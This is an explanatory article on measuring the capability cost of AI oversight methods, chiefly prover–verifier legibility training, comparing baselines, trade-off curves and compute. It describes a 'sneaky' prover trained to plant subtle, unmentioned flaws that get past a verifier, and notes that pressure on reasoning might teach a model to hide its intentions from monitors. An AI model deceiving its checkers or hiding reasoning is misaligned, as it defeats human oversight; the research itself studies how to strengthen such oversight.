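# Measuring the capability cost of an oversight method against fair baselines

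## Oversight methods, capability cost and the baseline

An oversight method is a training or deployment technique meant to make an AI model's work easier for people or weaker models to check. Interest in these methods comes from the worry that people become less able to judge models' answers as models take on harder problems. The wider research programme is called scalable oversight, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines its question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

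When developers use an oversight method to make a model's work checkable, the model may solve fewer problems or need more computation to solve the same number. This loss is the method's capability cost, which much of the literature calls an alignment tax. To measure it, researchers train or run one model with the method (the constrained run) and another without it (the baseline), then subtract one score from the other. The baseline should be identical to the constrained run except for the method, but it seldom is, and this causes most of the difficulty.

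### How the methods work

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its final answer, and asking for one tends to raise accuracy. In reinforcement learning on answer correctness, the model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used four attempts per problem and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution nobody can follow gets the same reward as a clear one with the same answer.

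*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, examines legibility, which is how easily a person or weaker model can tell whether a solution is correct. On grade-school mathematics, training for correctness alone produced accurate solutions that people had trouble judging under time pressure. The researchers instead trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution is correct, then rewarded a larger "prover" model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to the verifier. Half the time the prover played a "sneaky" role and was rewarded for wrong solutions that got past the verifier, which gave the next verifier hard cases to learn from. Over successive rounds, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but the prover remained less accurate than the model trained for correctness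 alone. That difference in accuracy is the legibility tax.

In step-by-step feedback, people label each step of a solution as sound or unsound, and the model trains on those labels as well as on the final answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this supervision expensive and do not use it.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may spot a flaw more easily once an opponent points it out. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but consultancy did not. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

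Another approach is to read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is doing something dangerous. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of whether that can work, legibility (whether a human can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). Reading alone does not reduce the model's accuracy, but there is a capability cost when a developer trains a model differently, or picks a different model, to keep the reasoning readable.

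Best-of-n is a way to increase a model's accuracy after training. The model writes n answers and a checker keeps the one it scores highest, which takes roughly n times the computation of a single answer. Researchers use it with both the oversight methods and the baselines in these comparisons.

### The phrase "alignment tax"

The idea is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared a careful project to build advanced AI with one that cuts every corner. He claimed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less, if both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. Without that condition, the careful project might be slower because it had worse ideas or fewer resources, and we could learn little about alignment from its delay.

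By 2020 "alignment tax" was a common term. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano, in a talk that April, with separating two responses to it: getting developers to pay the tax, and reducing it. Shortly before, *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had split the underlying problem into performance, cost and date, meaning whether a safe system performs as well as its rivals, costs as little and arrives as soon. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. The entry also describes the extremes, from no tax, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to the maximum tax, where an aligned system can do nothing at all.

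*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic's models with and without a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On Python programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse but made the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. The paper presents these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses".

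Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, gave the division that most later work takes over.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores less than Z, the difference is the tax. (Leike also restates it as extra compute.)
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, compute, pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that does not grow with the size of the model.
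- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a pretrained model and one aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months; by the time of the post, about three.

How large a performance tax is tolerable depends on who bears it. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch suppliers, whereas a lab using AI for alignment research could perhaps accept a tenfold or even hundredfold tax. If that research would otherwise take 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would bring it to 11%.

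A tax can also be negative, meaning that the model scores higher with the alignment or oversight method than without it. Leike reports that alignment fine-tuning sometimes raised benchmark scores, and that people preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions, which would make nearly any raw model more useful, and Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own. How much the sign of a tax means therefore depends on the baseline model.

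### Before-and-after against a parallel run

Two definitions are in use. The before-and-after definition scores a model, applies the method, and scores it again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe the same model after safety training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses the phrase in much the same sense when it cites base models that outperform their aligned variants on reasoning benchmarks.

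Under the parallel-run definition, two copies of the same starting model get the same training, except that only one gets the oversight method. The capability cost is the difference in capability between them at the end of training.

The prover–verifier experiments show that the sign of the measured capability cost can depend on the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues' legible prover finished above its own starting point but below a parallel run trained only for correctness, so its capability cost is negative by the first comparison and positive by the second. Kim and Lee's smaller re-run found the same pattern, with 9.6% for the base model, 22.3% for the prover and 57.0% for the correctness-only model. One can therefore report a gain of 12.7 points over the base model or a loss of 34.7 points against the correctness-only model.

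Only the parallel run shows what the model lost because of the method, because it allows a comparison with the model the developers would have had if they had done everything else and left the method out. A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that happened between the two tests. In the prover–verifier case, that included a lot of useful practice at mathematics, and the gains from it were larger than the loss and hid it.

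The error can also run the other way. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings, then compared it with its own starting checkpoint on three tasks. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from text, by 3.52 at writing structured tool calls, and by 30 at sorting queries into five categories. The sorting task requires a bare label, but no training pair covered it and most pairs favoured long analytical prose. Perhaps almost any training on such data would have made short answers worse, whatever the objective. Yuan does not attribute the drop to any one part of the training, and leaves to future work a control run that might help identify the cause.

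A before-and-after comparison is sometimes good enough. Askell and colleagues changed only the text given to the model, so the model without the prompt was nearly a parallel run, though they also recast each question as a dialogue. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered accuracy slightly, and formatting choices changed the score much more. A before-and-after comparison is also the right one for someone who has the original model and wants to know whether to replace it.

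Some papers use both baselines. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, and sets it to zero whenever performance improves, so the tax can't be negative. Later, in designing the training step, the paper compares each update with the one that reasoning data alone would have produced, which is a parallel run one step long.

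### Splitting the measured gap

A real baseline usually differs from the constrained run in more than the method. Let G be the measured gap, the baseline's score minus the constrained run's, averaged over enough repeated runs that luck plays no part. Then

$$G = C + D_{\text{compute}} + D_{\text{data}} + D_{\text{tuning}} + D_{\text{elicitation}}$$

C is the true cost of the method. Each D is the change in the gap, in points, caused by the two systems having unequal amounts of one of the following: computation, training examples and labels, effort spent tuning settings such as the learning rate, or elicitation (the prompting, tools, reasoning budget and fine-tuning used to bring out what a model can do). D is positive when the inequality favours the baseline, which inflates the measured cost, and negative when it favours the constrained run, which lowers it.

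The equation holds by construction. D_compute is the change in the constrained run's score when its compute is matched to the baseline's. Matching the data, then the tuning, then the elicitation, while keeping each earlier change, gives the other terms in the same way. The two systems then differ only in the method, so the remaining gap is C. The size of each matching term depends on the order of the steps, because extra compute may help a well-tuned run more than a badly tuned one, but the sum of these terms does not.

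Suppose the baseline scores 74 and the constrained run scores 64. This 10-point gap could have two different causes.

| Points | Baseline better supplied | Constrained run better supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap, G | 10 | 10 |
| Compute | +3 | −2 |
| Data and labels | +1 | 0 |
| Tuning | +2 | −2 |
| Elicitation | +1 | −1 |
| True cost, C | 3 | 15 |

In the left-hand column, the baseline trained for longer, saw some extra labelled problems, had a learning-rate search, unlike the constrained run, and was tested with a prompt written for it. With the same advantages, the constrained run rises to 71. In the right-hand column, the researchers trained the constrained run for longer, spent weeks tuning its settings but copied the baseline's from an older paper, and allowed it more room to reason at test time. If those advantages help the baseline as much, it rises to 79 and the gap widens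 to 15. Someone who reads only the two headline scores cannot tell these cases apart.

C is defined for a stated set of tasks, scoring method and model size. Losses on Yuan's three tasks ranged from almost nothing to 30 points, and the scoring mattered as much as the choice of task. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 0.616 under exact string matching and 0.988 once the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. Model size also matters, since the prompt that hurt Anthropic's small models helped its large ones.

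Unequal comparisons tend to benefit whoever ran the experiment. An under-tuned baseline makes a method's capability cost look smaller, which helps its advocates, while an under-tuned constrained run makes the cost look larger, which helps critics and inventors of rival methods. This can happen without cheating, because people know their own system best. They notice and fix its problems, but are apt to take the other system's poor score at face value. An overstated cost can lead developers to pass over a method whose actual cost would have been acceptable. A hidden cost surfaces after adoption, when customers find that a competitor's model does the job better.

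Debate research has also used baselines that favor the method when measuring its benefits. Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy and makes debate look better by comparison. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this with a consultancy baseline that has no critic but doesn't assign any model an answer to defend.

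Kim and Lee's experiment may instead have overstated the capability loss, since they were proposing a replacement for Kirchner and colleagues' method. They measured a loss of nearly 35 points for the older method, but put the loss in the original experiment at about 20. They also used a much weaker model. They acknowledge that their prover wrote its proof without first writing a chain of thought, which may have been another main cause of the loss.

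## The legibility tax in prover–verifier training

Kirchner and colleagues took both the prover and the verifier from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. Both models had been lightly trained on mathematics, including human-written proofs and derivations, but neither had the long further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The problems came from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, plus 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. The researchers split the problems in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

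### One round of training

A round starts with the verifier, which gives every solution z to a problem x a score V(x, z). The researchers train it on a set of solutions, half of them right and half wrong. For each pair of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, training increases

$$\sigma\big(V(x, z_{\text{right}}) - V(x, z_{\text{wrong}})\big)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value is close to 1 when the verifier scores the right solution far above the wrong one. In the first round, all the solutions come from the prover in its initial state. In later rounds the researchers replace some of them with solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones.

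The prover trains next, in a role picked at random for each problem. In both roles its instructions ask for a detailed explanation that would help a student. In the sneaky role they also ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and for no mention of the flaw. The prover writes several solutions to the same problem in the same role, and the verifier scores them. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average of its batch, the solution's reward is

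$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where a is +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it does not. So correctness only counts for solutions with above-average scores. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions, and their scores average 1.0:

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward for correctness alone | Reward in the game |
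|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 2.0 | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than an incorrect but fairly convincing one. The researchers chose this reward to prioritize convincingness, although in the theory they start from, a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. With this reward, some loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

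They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the verifier's score to any solution that fits the role and a flat −2 to any that does not. Training went less well, and they guess that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics. They did not show that version's solutions to people, so the published tax is for the reward that did most for legibility. A reward with more weight on accuracy might have had a smaller tax, if its training problems could be fixed.

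The prover's training phase ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models and changes only the mix of solutions the verifier trains on. Because of this restart, the final helpful prover has had just one round of training, however many rounds came before it. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the whole procedure ends once the sneaky prover can no longer get wrong solutions past the verifier.

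The size of the verifier also matters. Training went much the same way with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training was unstable and the prover became weak and hard to follow. Asked for the age of a girl's father, one such prover repeatedly wrote "this means" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was strong but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that both failures have causes other than badly chosen training settings, but they cannot rule out that explanation.

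### Accuracy and legibility of the three models

The baseline was trained only for correctness, starting from the same initial model and using the same algorithm and the same penalty for drifting from that model. During training, its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways within one text. Later they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

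Kirchner and colleagues plot the accuracies without printing the numbers. Kim and Lee give them as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI reports that the method kept half of the gain from correctness-only training, which would put the initial model at about 40%. All three values fall within the plot's accuracy range of 30% to 90%, but they are round numbers and each could be a few points off.

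| Model | Accuracy on test problems | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | about 40% | Reliably |
| Trained for correctness only | about 80% | Less accurately and more slowly |
| Helpful prover, end of training | about 60% | About as well as the initial model's |

The legibility tax is therefore about 20 points. That doubles the model's error rate, from about 20% to about 40%, which may matter more to a user who has to deal with the mistakes.

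The legibility results come from 75 paid evaluators, who had 45 seconds to read a problem and a proposed solution and mark it true or false. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and had to guess if time ran out. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Evaluators got no feedback on their judgements and worked for at most four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. The researchers dropped four people whose results looked like chance and kept 15,983 judgements. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

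Some of that increase may come from the choice of problems. The researchers used a problem only if the model had produced both right and wrong solutions to it, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. A more accurate model solves the easy problems every time, so this rule probably left the correctness-only model with harder problems than the others. People's accuracy in judging its solutions fell most on the problems it could not solve reliably. This does not affect the 20-point tax, but the gain in legibility may be smaller than it looks.

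### Where the two runs differed

The helpful prover and the correctness-only model differ in other ways besides the use of a verifier, and most of these differences probably make the legibility tax look larger than it is.

The measured legibility tax may be too high, because the helpful prover had to work out its answer in the same text that the verifier scored for clarity. Longer, messier text can help a model solve a problem, and the correctness-only model could write whatever helped. For the helpful prover, any pressure to write clearly was also pressure on its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues point this out and say that their measurement of the trade-off "may be overly pessimistic". They suggest training one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a readable justification, which might give legibility with little or no loss of accuracy.

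The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single model with two sets of instructions, so about half of its training went into learning to be wrong. Its accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, and the researchers name the shared weights as a possible cause. The solutions that people judged came from the last checkpoint (saved copy of the model) in each round, after accuracy had fallen. If the 60% also comes from those checkpoints, an earlier checkpoint or a separate model for each role would probably have scored higher, and the tax would be smaller.

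Stopping rules probably push in the same direction. The correctness-only run lasted a fixed 8,000 steps, but the helpful prover's rounds stopped when the sneaky prover had caught up, whether or not the helpful prover was at its best. The researchers report no qualitative difference between rounds that did and did not stop early. That is some reassurance about the general pattern, but little evidence about differences of a few points in accuracy.

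One could also have stopped the correctness-only run earlier. "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" notes that an earlier checkpoint would have been less accurate but more legible, and that there is no known principled way to decide when to stop for legibility. In the study, people saw solutions from steps 3,000 and 7,000 of that run. As an invented example, suppose a checkpoint near step 3,000 scored 68% and people could judge its solutions as well as the helpful prover's. Training with the verifier would then have lost 8 points compared with stopping sooner, and the other 12 points would have been lost with either method. Comparing the helpful prover with the most accurate and least legible checkpoint therefore gives the largest possible tax. The earlier checkpoint would also make the method look less useful, because people could have had the same legibility without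 it.

Solution length affects the measured tax in both directions. The correctness-only model wrote longer answers and solved each problem several times, so part of its advantage came from extra computation at test time, which inflates the tax. Its solutions eventually reached the maximum allowed length, which made accuracy drop sharply at step 8,000. The human test avoided this drop by using the model from step 7,000, but if the limit was already cutting off some solutions by then, the baseline scored lower than it could have, and the true tax is larger than 20 points.

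The fairness of the training settings is harder to judge. The researchers kept the defaults from ChatGPT's training for the optimiser, the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the initial model. They mainly tuned how many of the verifier's training solutions came from each earlier round, based on whether the verifier became harder to fool. They did not tune the helpful prover for accuracy, which may inflate the tax. But they don't seem to have tuned the correctness-only run either, and a better-tuned baseline might have beaten 80%. Using the same drift penalty for both runs may not be a fair match, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which were on different scales.

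The choice of problems may hide some of the legibility tax. Grade-school word problems have short and fairly standard solutions, so writing a clear solution is often also a good way to find the answer. On problems that need long exploration, having to be clear from the first line could lower accuracy much more. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the initial model had also seen some GSM problems during its light mathematical training, which made it easier for the helpful prover to be right. They repeated the game with a model that had no such training and found similar dynamics, but on the same easy dataset.

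The initial model also had a different prompt from the trained ones. Its prompt contained two worked examples, one of which implausibly concludes that a woman is 126.5 years old. A better prompt might have raised its score. If it had started at 50% instead of 40%, the game would have kept a third of the gain from correctness training rather than half. The 20-point tax does not depend on the starting point, so it would not have changed.

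### A separate translator

Kim and Lee, of KAIST, tried the two-model approach in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working as a proof that is easier to check. The translator plays the prover–verifier game, keeping the solver's answer in its faithful role and arguing for a wrong one in its sneaky role. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses reward for being convincing, which discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes look good.

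The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model from 2023, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The researchers used 16,000 problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models, and tested on another 1,024:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from a rerun of the original game | 22.3% |

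The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is one problem out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The match was also nearly guaranteed, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and the translator's reward depends on doing so. It did so on 99.8% of the test problems. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the solver's answer would have scored just as well on accuracy. Whether the tax has gone therefore depends on whether the proofs are easier to check, and the study provides much less evidence about that.

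Kim and Lee acknowledge that they did not test legibility on people. They report that the translator's proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They also report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, a sign that the verifier was getting harder to fool. One of their printed examples asks how many books a library lent over two days, if it lent 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. By round 8, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126 and then answers 168 without writing down the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. A reader can easily spot the difference here, but the shorter proof omits the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. This is only one example, but it shows why a shorter proof is not necessarily easier to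 check.

The translator also adds computation on every question. The solver and translator can each write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so the system's maximum output is twice the solver's. A fair account would convert this extra computation into the same units as the lost accuracy before concluding that the legibility tax is zero.

Another limit is that the reader sees a proof written after the answer was fixed. The translator is instructed to follow the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer. The proof can help someone decide whether the answer is right, but it is weaker evidence of how the solver found it, which matters if the overseer is looking for signs of bad intentions. Kirchner and colleagues saw an advantage in leaving the original reasoning alone, because training pressure on it could lower accuracy and might also teach a model to hide its intentions.

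### How the rerun departs from the original

The 22.3% comes from a rerun of the original game with several changes. Kim and Lee rescaled the score and gave the sneaky prover access to the answer because training was otherwise too slow.

| | Original | Rerun | Probable effect on the measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Llama-2-7B-chat | Unclear; the starting accuracy is far lower |
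| Verifier | About 1/1,000 of the prover's pretraining compute | Qwen2-1.5B, about a fifth of the prover's parameters | Unclear |
| Verifier's training | Ranks pairs of solutions | Classifies each solution as right or wrong | Small |
| Verifier's score in the reward | Minus the batch average | Also divided by the batch's spread | Unclear |
| Sneaky prover's input | The problem | The problem and the correct answer | May inflate it |
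| Learning algorithm | PPO | RLOO, a simpler method | Unclear |
| Instructions to the prover | One set | A different set | Unclear |

The change in the verifier's training probably matters little, since Kirchner and colleagues found the two kinds of training interchangeable in early experiments. Giving the sneaky prover the correct answer might matter more. In the original game, the sneaky prover needed some idea of the right answer to avoid it, so it got some practice solving problems. In the rerun it could skip this, which would leave the shared model with less mathematical practice.

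The small size of the trained add-on could also have widened the gap, though it isn't on the list of changes. For reinforcement learning, Kim and Lee trained only a rank-1 LoRA, a very small add-on to the model's weights. The solver used it to learn one job, while the prover had to learn two opposite jobs with an add-on of the same size.

The rerun ended at round 4, because the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the data. This may have been the intended ending, since OpenAI says training should stop when the sneaky prover can no longer fool the verifier. But the model was weak and already struggling with the mathematics, so it might not have been good enough at deception to keep the game going. In that case the verifier would have stopped improving for the wrong reason. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some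 steps within a round.

### How much of the gap comes from legibility

Two research groups, using different model families and different versions of the training, found that the prover trained in the game was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The direction of the effect on grade-school mathematics is therefore fairly secure, but its size is much less certain. The original prover kept about half of the available gain in accuracy, while the prover in the rerun kept about 27% (12.7 of 47.4 points). The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell whether the rerun's weaker model caused the larger loss.

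Neither study separates the effect of the verifier's reward from the effect of having no private reasoning. As Kim and Lee acknowledge, the prover in their rerun had no reasoning step before its proof, whereas their translator could see the solver's complete working. Their comparison of 56.9% with 22.3% is therefore between a system with both private reasoning and a separate solver and a system with neither.

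Two choices are involved, and an experiment could vary them one at a time:

| Training reward | Everything the model writes is scored | The model reasons privately, then writes a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.0% | Not run |
| Correctness and the verifier's score | 22.3% | Not run with a single prover; 56.9% with a separate solver and translator |

A useful missing comparison is a single prover that plays the original game but can first reason in text that the verifier never scores. If it reached, say, 50%, most of the 35-point loss would come from the lack of private reasoning, and developers could avoid it without training a translator. If it stayed near 25%, the cause would more likely be the reward itself, the shared weights or the small add-on, and a separate model would be worth its extra computation. The same experiment on the original GPT-4 models would show how much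 of the 20 points is due to the legibility requirement.

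## Expressing the cost as a trade-off curve and as extra compute

Kirchner and colleagues' prover lost about 20 points of accuracy, and the prover in Kim and Lee's rerun lost about 35. We cannot tell from these figures which loss was worse, because the value of a point depends on where it falls on the scale. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half the remaining errors and is usually much harder.

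Points on different tests are not interchangeable either. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a larger gain in ability than 5% on another. Equal drops in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, can also take very different amounts of data and compute. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that lowering loss from 10 to 9, when a model is still close to guessing, takes far less of both than lowering it from 3 to 2.

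A method's capability cost also means little without its benefit. Suppose method A lowers capability by 5 points and raises people's accuracy at judging solutions from 65% to 70%, while method B lowers capability by 10 points and raises accuracy to 85%. A has the smaller cost, but if developers pushed A until people reached 85%, the model might lose 20 points, or people might never reach 85%.

### The trade-off curve

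The remedy is to fix the level of oversight benefit before comparing costs. Let K(s) be the best capability a method can reach while its oversight benefit is at least s, for example while people judge at least 85% of solutions correctly. Plotting K(s) for every s gives the method's trade-off curve. If K₀ is the baseline's capability, then

$$\text{cost}(s) = K_0 - K(s)$$

The capability costs of two methods can be compared only at the same s, because the method that loses less capability at a low s can lose more at a high s.

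Researchers trace the curve by running the method at several strengths. In the prover–verifier game, they could vary the size of the verifier, the number of rounds or the weight of the verifier's score in the reward. The 20-point legibility tax is the capability cost at a single setting. Researchers may not have tried the best settings, so a measured curve can lie below the true one, which makes the capability cost look too high.

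Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured curves of this kind for a different safety technique. They wanted to reduce models' medical knowledge while preserving their knowledge of biology, so they used a classifier to filter medical text out of the training data. They varied the classifier's strictness so that it removed between 3% and 50% of the text, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens gave better results on biology than removing whole documents. Comparing a single run of each kind could easily have misled them, because a lenient document filter harms biology less than a strict token filter.

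A trade-off curve can still hide part of a method's capability cost if its points used different amounts of compute. Shilov and colleagues tested ways of removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and drew a curve for each from checkpoints saved during training. One older technique had much the same curve as filtering out the biology articles, but by the end of training it had only reached the point that the filtered model reached after 20% of its run. It therefore needed about five times the compute to reach the same point on the curve. K(s) should be measured at a fixed compute budget to account for this difference.

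The curve need not slope downwards everywhere. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models during reinforcement learning and found a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rose together on mathematics but often moved in opposite directions elsewhere. In Qwen3-4B, they moved in opposite directions on mathematics and together on code. These are correlations, so they do not show the best capability reachable at each level of monitorability. In the smaller model, training on instruction following alone gave high monitorability but substantially reduced performance.

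### Young's geometric frontier

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a trade-off curve mathematically. At each layer, a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the arrow along one direction, v, makes the model safer, and that moving it along another, c, makes it better at some task. Training shifts the arrow, and a penalty for drifting from the initial model limits the length of the shift to a budget B. The safety gain Δ_S is the part of the shift along v, and the capability change Δ_C is the part along c.

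If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}, \qquad |\Delta_C| \le B$$

The two terms correspond to two parts of the shift. Δ_C determines how far the shift goes along c, and a fraction cos α of that movement counts towards safety. The rest of the budget, given by the square root, can go at right angles to c. This movement doesn't change capability, and a fraction sin α of it counts towards safety.

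With a budget of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Angle α | Capability change at maximum safety | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Young's tax rate, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1 |

At 120°, a developer can get 0.87 of the possible 1.00 in safety without losing any capability, 0.96 by losing 0.25, and the full 1.00 by losing 0.50. If real trade-offs have this shape, the capability loss at the most extreme setting is a poor guide to the loss at a slightly less extreme one.

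Young describes an angle of 0° as an unavoidable trade-off in which safety gains come at the expense of capability, but at 0° the paper's formula reduces to Δ_S = Δ_C, so the two rise together. Maximizing safety reduces capability only when the angle is greater than 90°, and the loss is one-for-one at 180°. For a single capability, the tax rate τ equals cos² α, so it is the same whether cos α is positive or negative. A developer who measured τ = 0.25 would also need to know the sign of cos α to tell whether the model's capability would improve or get worse.

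These capability changes compare the model before and after training. A parallel run that used its whole budget on capability would gain 1.00, so capability at maximum safety is 1 − cos α lower than in that run, which is 0.50 at 60°, 1.00 at 90° and 1.50 at 120°. There is a capability cost even at 90°, which Young treats as free, if the developer could have used the same training to make the model more capable.

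The result depends on the strong assumptions that safety and capability each correspond to a straight direction, that the shift is small enough not to change these directions, and that one average shift can represent the different shifts that different inputs produce. The basic formula also penalizes drift equally in every direction, though Young shows how to relax this. The theory takes the safety direction as given, so it cannot be used to check whether a developer has chosen the wrong one. Young ran no experiments and explicitly does not count the earlier findings that fit the theory as evidence for it. The theory may fit legibility poorly, because legibility is a property of a whole written solution and may not have a single direction inside the model. For now, the formula is more useful for illustrating how capability cost might rise than for calculating it.

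### Extra compute when the model answers

Leike proposed a unit that depends less on the benchmark's scale. The tax is T% if the constrained run needs T% more compute at inference (when the model answers questions) to match the baseline's score. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives two examples. Running best-of-2 on every task is a 100% tax, and running best-of-4 on 10% of tasks is a 4 × 10% = 40% tax.

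The two examples count differently. Best-of-2 means one extra answer per task, hence 100%. Best-of-4 means three extra answers, so on 10% of tasks the tax is 30%. Over 100 tasks, the baseline writes 100 answers, while the constrained system writes one answer for 90 tasks and four for the other 10, a total of 130. Leike's 40% would be right if the system wrote one answer to every task, discarded it on the difficult ones and then wrote four more. In general, with n answers on a fraction f of tasks,

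$$T = 100 \times f \times (n - 1)$$

The legibility tax makes a good worked example. The helpful prover solves about 60% of problems and the correctness-only model about 80%. If the prover's attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out a right answer whenever there is one, the prover fails only when all n attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.4ⁿ. Matching the baseline requires 0.4ⁿ = 0.2, so

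$$n = \frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln 0.4} \approx 1.8$$

Two attempts are therefore enough and bring accuracy to 84%. The tax is 100%, or less if the system stops once it has a right answer. A perfect checker would request a second attempt only on the 40% of problems the prover got wrong, so reaching the same 84% would take 40% more compute than a single attempt.

By the same calculation, Kim and Lee's loss was larger in compute as well as in points. Going from 22.3% to 57.0% needs n ≈ 3.3, or four attempts in practice. A one-point gain takes about 3% more compute starting from 50% and about 18% more starting from 98%.

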